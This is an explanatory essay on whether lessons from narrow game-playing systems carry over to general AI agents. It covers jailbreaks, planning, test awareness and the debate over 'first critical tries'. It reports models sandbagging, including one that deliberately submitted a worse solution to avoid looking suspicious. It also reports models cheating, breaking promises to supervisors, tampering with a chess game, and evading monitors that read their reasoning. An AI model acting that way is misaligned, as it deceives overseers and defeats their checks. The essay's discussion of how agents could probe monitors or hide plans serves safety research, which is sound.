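The closest counterpart to the attacks on KataGo is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model can find and exploit software flaws without help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

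The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the comparison isn't neutral. It also used a fixed set of simple attacks, and as with KataGo, resisting known attacks is weak evidence about the worst case. But the results show that models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how easily they fail, depending on how much effort their developers put into safeguards.

Robustness can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this partly fixed the problem.

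More thinking time seems to help language models resist adversarial attacks, as it helped KataGo. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but there were exceptions, including requests where it was unclear whether the rules forbade an answer.

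This looks more encouraging than KataGo's results against the cyclic attacker, but that attacker had trained against an opponent that used search. A similar test for language models would need attackers trained specifically against models that reason at length. Go also has no equivalent of an ambiguous request. KataGo's blunder was wrong under any reading of the rules, whereas whether a language model should help may depend on who is asking and why.

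The attacks on the Go program KataGo resemble jailbreaks, but people were already jailbreaking chatbots when the Go results appeared, and researchers had known for years that small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. The Go results added evidence that a system can be far better than any person on average and still have weaknesses of this kind.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is trained to predict the next one, so it might choose each word without regard to what comes later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, by having it write rhyming couplets.

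TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already represented words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit". It then wrote a line that led up to that word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it, much as a later rook move influenced Leela's choice of a knight move.

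*What's the plan?* (2026) tested this finding in many models with simpler methods. The researchers could change a rhyme or the answer to a question by altering a model's activations in advance. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, so the earlier word depends on the later one. The researchers found planning circuits that parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

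Rhymes and checkmates both suit this research because researchers know what a plan should look like before they search for one. In a couplet, the first line limits how the second can end. Researchers have no such guide for a model that is planning a week of programming work. A couplet also needs a much shorter plan, only about ten words long. Finding a planned word doesn't prove that the model compared several lines and picked the best. That part of planning was also the hardest to establish in the Sokoban network.

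A language model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to its plans. *What's the Plan?* cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote explanations that justified the wrong answer, so they must have been considering it before they wrote the explanation.

The work on games showed that training can produce planning in a network with no built-in planner. This made planning in language models more plausible, but researchers could not use it to predict which plans a language model would form or where the model would store them. The rhyme results resemble the Leela and Sokoban findings because in each case researchers found a representation of a future step in the network, changed it, and saw the network act differently.

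### Recognising a test

Ofria's digital organisms replicated slowly during tests, although they had no representation of a test. Language models, by contrast, can recognise a test from its content. Among the main findings Mowshowitz lists from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

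Signs of awareness don't show whether a model acts differently because of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. peralice added one sentence to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Anthropic model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
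|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence hardly affected the older model but removed most of the newer one's cheating. On peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Those averages don't show how much of the improvement came from recognising the benchmark. The comparison in the table is tentative, since it took a couple of days and used a single environment. The sentence might also reduce cheating simply by reminding a model to behave well. Trying an equally serious reminder that doesn't mention a test would help to separate the two explanations.

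Researchers have also looked for this awareness inside models, with tools like those used on chess networks. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and reduced its reward, so the model had been using that representation.

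A model can recognise that it is in a test and still misjudge what the test rewards. OpenAI describes models that correctly identified a test of whether they would refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concluded that obeying would score well. After long training aimed only at capabilities, this kind of reasoning became so elaborate that the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model believed it was in a test.

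The organisms had already shown one part of this, that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary conditions. But they offer no precedent for an incident that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The robot hand misled its judges because they rewarded what looked like a grasp, whereas the Mythos model's reasoning referred to a possible checker and what that checker would suspect.

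### Siding with the grader

In CoinRun's training levels, nobody could tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level. The same ambiguity arises when an automated grader scores a language model's outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what they want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI cite the CoinRun agent as a famous example of an AI producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

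Moving the coin revealed what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or treated it as a test.

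Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing to complete a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
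| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had trained on any of the documents, so believing that a grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. Believing that a grader rewards honesty made it keep most of its promises, but learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

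Before they studied honesty, the researchers had used the method on trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law. Suppose a model uses double quotes at rate $R_1$ when it believes that the grader prefers them and users don't, and at rate $R_2$ when it believes the reverse. The researchers measured

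$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Log odds allow comparison between habits that start from different rates, since a rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points. On this scale, the gap in promise-breaking was about 0.7 for the early version of o3 and 4.2 for the late one.

Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and the law grew during training. The gaps among those three changed little, which suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

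Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had each trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to the training of that model, which began with a preference for the grader, but the method may also be somewhat biased towards the grader.

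They also found a link between cheating and siding with the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the model's beliefs about the grader changed how often it followed one programming style habit by 33 percentage points on average. After reinforcement learning that taught the model to cheat on tests, the change was 86 points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the change from 2 points to 15.

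The CoinRun result predicted the form of this problem, and the researchers cite it, but the remedy may not work here. Moving the coin in some training levels worked because running right no longer earned the reward there. A model that works out what each grader rewards will also earn the reward in new environments, so adding more environments may not produce any errors for training to correct.

The experiments used versions of o3 that had no safety training and had deliberately been given false beliefs about the grader, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that the public used.

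### Reasoning about future training

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report a behaviour with no counterpart in any of the game-playing systems. While reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, they noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would affect later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make it more likely in future. It then took this into account when deciding what to do.

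The researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model could use the same reasoning to protect a bad goal, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change the goal. Højmark and Newman don't report that GLM-5.3 did this. Their examples show that the model can reason this way without prompting, but not how often it does or whether the reasoning ever affected its actual training.

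Højmark and Newman offer several hypotheses about its origin, and their best guess connects it to the o3 results. They suspect that reinforcement learning first taught the model to reason at length about graders and rewards, and that this developed into reasoning about the updates that follow from the rewards. One way to check would be to search transcripts from successive stages of training for which kind of reasoning appeared first.

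Among the domain-limited systems, the tree-chopping agent comes closest, because its actions also changed what it later learned. But it had no information about training and couldn't have chosen an action for its effect on what it would learn. The warning about that possibility came from theory, not from experience with narrow systems. In their 2019 work on mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues argued that a system that understood its training might behave well to avoid being modified.

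## Whether these lessons reach agents that can model their overseers

None of the narrow systems was able to behave well in training in order to protect its goals. Alignment researchers therefore disagree about how much these systems, and weaker AI systems in general, reveal about agents that can do this.

### Practising on models that know more than their judges

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy proposed that researchers practise alignment on "narrowly superhuman" models. Cotra used the term for models that could outdo some large group of people at a particular task, not for narrow systems like AlphaZero. The main example was the language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of text about illness and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, so it tended to imitate a random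 internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people can get a model to use information they lack, and how they can tell whether its answers are the best it can give.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, is superhuman in a much stronger sense than GPT-3, since even top players may fail to recognise its best moves as good. But Cotra set it aside because the result of each game is an adequate training signal, so nobody has to judge the moves. Cotra preferred "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, which have no such signal. Cotra did suggest that researchers could develop tools that let professionals learn Go from AlphaGo Zero's network, then use similar tools on a model that picks stocks. Schut and colleagues later tried something like the first step, using chess instead of Go.

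To measure progress on fuzzy tasks, Cotra suggested "sandwiching" a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. For a model that writes code, this would work as follows:

1. Expert programmers train one copy with demonstrations and feedback. Its performance sets the standard.
2. People who can't program train another copy. The researchers may give them any help except expert judgement. For example, other models could explain technical terms, or the researchers could split each problem into small parts.
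3. The researchers compare the two copies.

Suppose the experts' copy solves 90% of a set of problems, and non-programmers produce a copy that solves 60% when they work unaided and 84% with help. The help has closed 24 points of the 30-point gap, or 80%. If the same kind of help also worked in economics and translation, Cotra would expect it to have a good chance of working on a model that knows more than any expert, where nobody can set the standard.

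Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft. He was more positive about the proposal than about most alignment research, but warned that a success might depend on conditions that would not last. For example, the model might be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or might not anticipate that experts would check its answers. A model that did anticipate this could answer honestly whenever experts might be checking, and a sandwiching experiment would then reveal no problem.

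Cotra conceded that the proposed projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well only until training ends, but expected milder versions of that problem to appear first. When Cotra later wrote about how naive training methods could lead to an AI takeover, a reader asked whether this meant abandoning sandwiching. Cotra was "still fairly optimistic" about it because researchers could use it to test more careful methods, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge.

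### Would a perfect Go player be safe?

Cotra's draft said that Go doesn't really have an alignment problem. Yudkowsky replied that having a game result nobody can corrupt solves only part of the problem, because inner alignment remains open. The rules that decide who won don't determine what the winning network is trying to do.

Yudkowsky compared Go with two extremes. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy, so a system trained on it soon has nothing left to learn. In a real-world task, greater intelligence could keep improving the results, so training might continue to make the system smarter until it was dangerous. Yudkowsky thought the outcome for Go depended on the training method. Some methods might produce a system that only plays extremely good Go, while others might produce an optimizer that plays Go and would also kill people. Cotra changed the text to say that Go has no *outer* alignment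 problem, and added that inner alignment problems might appear at some scale.

Researchers have found no sign that Go or chess programs are close to the dangerous case, in which a system models its overseers. Their networks receive only the board position and a few other facts needed to apply the rules, so more training can teach them about the game but not about people. The danger would be more realistic if developers gave the same task to a system that already knew about the world. When Palisade's researchers told language models to beat Stockfish, some of the models tampered with the computer running the game.

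Yudkowsky also suggested that the best kind of powerful AI might be superhuman at engineering but worse than people at modelling and manipulating humans, "if such a thing is at all possible". Cotra agreed that this could be very good, because people could use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects without first learning to supervise a system that was superhuman at everything. Such a system would also have much less strategic generality than a general agent, so lessons from narrow systems would apply to it more directly.

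Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives two reasons to doubt that developers could build a highly capable system that cannot model its overseers. First, a method good enough to solve hard problems usually solves neighbouring problems too, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Second, developers train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, from which the models learn about people and AI. Today's general agents fit the second point, since the models that write software also know a great deal about their users and how developers train AI.

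### The argument from a single critical try

*AGI Ruin* also makes a well-known argument against relying on experience with weaker systems. If an AI system has the wrong goals when it becomes capable of killing everyone, nobody survives to correct the mistake, so developers have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but their methods must then work in conditions where nobody could safely test them.

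In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of a colleague, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could test him first by making him the mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour might reflect their power over him more than his character.

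Developers could instead try to convince a weak AI system that it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems weak enough to be fooled. A more capable system might build a weapon or an escape route itself and understand in detail that it would work. To predict how that system would behave, developers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable. The first real test of that theory would come when a failure could kill everyone.

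*AGI Ruin* adds an argument about the order in which problems appear. Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, brings 21 alignment problems that appear one at a time as systems improve, and the eleventh is that a system changes its behaviour to look aligned. The last ten would then first arise in systems that may already be hiding problems. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, on purpose, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work on stronger systems.

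Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching space probes, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's experience with earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing, and excellent knowledge of the physics all helped, but they didn't prevent the loss.

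Engineers can correct some space probes from a distance, but the means of correction can fail too. NASA's Viking 1 lander could accept new software by radio. In 1982, engineers sent a battery software update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and they never regained contact. Developers who plan to retrain an AI system if it misbehaves face a similar risk, since the system might resist the retraining.

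The probes illustrate a different difficulty from the story about Bob. The Mars Observer failed in unfamiliar conditions, but it could not have deliberately behaved well in the vacuum chamber to ensure its launch. Narrow systems provide plenty of evidence about failure in unfamiliar conditions. The CoinRun agent failed as soon as the coin moved, and KataGo kept losing to attackers it had not trained against. Neither could tell a test from real use and behave well only during the test, so their failures provide no direct evidence about what a system like Bob would do.

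Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares part of this concern. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as writing that problems seem particularly likely when an AI system becomes more powerful than humans. He writes that its possible actions then expand greatly, "including hiding its actions or deceiving humans about them".

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* claims more broadly that people almost by definition can't understand how a system that out-thinks them will think. Chess and Go are evidence against this. Nobody can reliably predict KataGo's moves, but researchers found a weakness in its judgement and traced some of it to particular parts of the network. KataGo didn't obstruct the researchers, but a system that understood what they were doing might.

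### The case for learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method that trained the robot hand, agrees that there will be a first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier failures. He writes that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and interpretability standards that they can't yet meet.

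Christiano also doubts there will be a drastic jump from safe systems to dangerous ones. Christiano expects developers to be "continuously training as intelligence gradually increases", rather than aligning a weak system and then suddenly making it brilliant. Christiano doesn't expect systems to conceal their abilities for long either, because training constantly rewards impressive work and so selects against any system that holds back. Developers would have seen other systems do something slightly less impressive before any AI system could design deadly nanotechnology.

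Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. This also weakens the argument about the order of problems. Unsolved deception will kill developers whatever the later problems are, but if they solve it, they can study those problems in systems that no longer hide them.

However, training in small steps does not guarantee small changes in behaviour. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, performance on the real task suddenly dropped as the size of the agents' networks gradually increased. A general agent might be able to hide such a change, which those agents couldn't do. Christiano concedes that once an AI system is capable enough, a very wide range of motivations would lead it to do what training rewards, because doing so preserves its influence. Good behaviour in training would then reveal little about its goals. He also expects that companies can sell valuable AI products without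 solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith points out that a critical try isn't necessarily dangerous. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People have also done complex things, such as landing on the Moon, correctly the first time by practising in similar enough conditions. The worrying claim about AI, that no safe conditions are similar enough, needs its own argument.

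Carlsmith defines the critical try as the moment when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. One agent might have this advantage alone, several might have it if they coordinated, or many might have it if they sought power separately at around the same time. Carlsmith thinks developers should try to prevent any single agent from ever having it. Preventing a group from having it is harder, because people will probably use some powerful agents to restrain others.

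In an online exchange with Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Yudkowsky used rough numbers to describe a case where two dozen things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one, and developers fail to foresee six of them. He said everyone dies if those six changes break a third of the developers' solutions.

Shlegeris replied that machine learning doesn't normally bring so many sudden changes. Shlegeris also argued that the danger of relying on safety methods in an untested situation depends on how that situation differs from the tested ones. The difference is frightening if the AI system is working against its overseers, because it will behave badly only when it expects to succeed. Otherwise, there is much less reason to expect its behaviour to change when it becomes able to take over.

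Another reader objected that Yudkowsky's numbers lead to disaster only if every solution is essential. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of still working. If the developers need all three, their chance of success is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 30\%$$

and if any one is enough, it is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 96\%$$

Both figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. An agent that understood its overseers could look for a weakness that all three safeguards share, so 96% would be too optimistic.

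The comments on *Irretrievability* show how far the two sides have converged. Several readers concluded that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for dangerous ones. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared this to an artist asking whether selling paintings will cover the month's rent, a question that isn't answered by saying that paintings bring in money. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky's historical analogies can't show how much will hold either.

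### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a finding about a narrow system should change someone's mind about general agents. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is some evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how strongly the hypothesis and its opposite predict the evidence. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

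Let $H$ be the hypothesis that current training methods often produce general agents that deliberately hide their flaws. Someone gives it a probability of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. The evidence is that nobody has ever caught a Go program deliberately hiding a flaw from its developers. If deliberate hiding requires a model of the overseer, a Go program can't do it whether $H$ is true or false. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1, so

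$$\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{1}{1}=\frac{3}{7}$$

and the probability of $H$ is still 30%. A million more games would multiply the odds by 1 each time.

Now take the hypothesis that general agents usually have blind spots that remain after developers train on known examples. Suppose its probability is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The evidence is that new cyclic attacks kept beating KataGo after it had trained against old ones. If this had an 80% chance of happening when the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the odds become

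$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\frac{8}{3}$$

which is a probability of 73%.

A sceptic could object that Go is peculiar. Self-play may leave blind spots that other kinds of training would remove, so KataGo would probably have failed even if general agents were robust. If the probability of that is 60% rather than 20%, the odds rise only to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. Much of the dispute about KataGo's relevance is about this one number. We also can't multiply the odds by four for each new attack, because the attacks hit the same program in much the same way. If a peculiarity of Go explains one of them, it probably explains them all.

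The same rule shows how strategic generality can make a test less useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a general agent has a wrong goal. An agent with the right goal always passes a certain test, and one with a wrong goal passes only 10% of the time if it doesn't know that it is being tested. After a pass, the probability of a wrong goal falls to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.2\times 0.1+0.8}\approx 2.4\%$$

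Now suppose that an agent with a wrong goal recognises the test 95% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 95.5%, and the probability of a wrong goal after a pass is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.955}{0.2\times 0.955+0.8}\approx 19.3\%$$

which is hardly lower than before the test. A failure would still prove that the goal was wrong, because in this example an agent with the right goal never fails. Developers who face such an agent therefore have more to gain from finding ways to provoke failures than from collecting more passes.

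### When a finding should carry over

A finding about a narrow system should carry over to a general agent if the same causes are present in the general agent and its broader strategic ability doesn't reverse the finding. For example, the boat-racing agent circled because circling scored more than racing, and a badly designed score could lead a general agent to exploit it in a similar way. But anyone watching could see the boat circling, and a general agent that knew it was being watched might cheat less openly.

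The conditions also apply to lessons about capability. *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody should expect AI to stall at the human level, because AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of self-play. Strategic generality gives no reason to expect a stall either. But AlphaZero improved so fast because it could play a great many games and the rules determined exactly who won each one. A computer can similarly check a formal proof in mathematics, but medical advice has no comparable test, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve at giving it.

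### Proxy goals

The narrow systems learned proxy goals either because the reward was wrong or because the training situations did not distinguish the right goal from a simpler one. Both causes are also present in general agents, since developers often rely on imperfect graders and no set of training tasks can cover everything an agent will meet.

One objection is that general agents start with an advantage over narrow ones. The CoinRun agent saw the coin as a few pixels and had no other information about what its designers wanted. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what people want before it receives any reward, so the intended goal might be among the easiest for it to learn.

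An agent's ability to model its overseers is a good reason to expect fewer crude mistakes. But as Yudkowsky often stresses, knowing what people want is different from wanting it. An early version of o3 that METR tested cheated on tasks even though it could say that its user wouldn't approve. An imperfect grader gives the same reward to an agent that understands its designers' intentions but ignores them as to one that never understood them. Agents that can model their overseers should therefore still tend to learn proxy goals, though probably in different forms.

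The methods that exposed proxy goals are less likely to carry over. Moving the coin worked because the CoinRun agent could not detect that it was being tested. A general agent might recognise a similar test and choose the coin for that reason.

### Blind spots

KataGo probably misjudged rings because its way of assessing groups worked in nearly all its training games. A general agent can also learn a shortcut that fails only in rare cases. It is less likely to have the weakness specific to self-play, because it first learns from text by millions of different people.

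Unlike KataGo, a general agent can also compensate for a blind spot by reading about an attack, noticing that a situation is odd, taking more time or asking someone for help. Longer reasoning protected OpenAI's o1 models from many attacks, which supports this objection. But these abilities help only if the agent notices that something is wrong. KataGo trained on many rings and still missed larger ones, and people still find new jailbreaks for models that have read about old ones. General agents should therefore also be at risk of blind spots, but KataGo's failure rates are almost no guide to how often they would fail.

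Strategically general agents could try to evade their overseers, a possibility that never arose in Go. Overseers often use AI models to monitor other models, and the monitors can have blind spots too. An agent trying to evade a monitor would look for cases it misjudges, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did with its opponent. That attacker needed extensive practice against a network that never changed, so developers could make the agent's task harder by limiting its access to the monitor and changing the monitor often.

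### Readable plans

Researchers have read plans inside the Sokoban network and Leela, and changed the networks' moves by editing those plans. Networks, including general agents, develop such plans when thinking ahead improves their results in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in a comparable way. Yudkowsky wanted Cotra's project to include this kind of research. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it.

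A general agent might learn to hide its plans. Yudkowsky compared tools for reading a model's thoughts to warning lights, which would go out once a model could conceal its thoughts without revealing that it intended to. No Sokoban network could do that, so the success of probes on Sokoban is poor evidence that they would work on an agent trying to defeat them. It is better evidence about agents that have no such aim, or that can't control their own activations well enough to pursue it. An agent can presumably control its words more easily than it can control the computation that produces them.

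Evan Hubinger, who commented on the same draft, thought that developers had already lost if a model was actively trying to trick their tools. Hubinger hoped they would use the tools earlier, to see what training was producing and change course before a deceptive model appeared. Rohin Shah, another commenter, added that overseers who can see a model's reasoning can reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason.

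Cotra was wary of training on what the tools show because it could teach a model to look good to the tools. Hubinger thought the risk was manageable because the training algorithm isn't clever, so a careful overseer could mostly avoid being fooled by it. He did not expect this to hold for a deceptive model.
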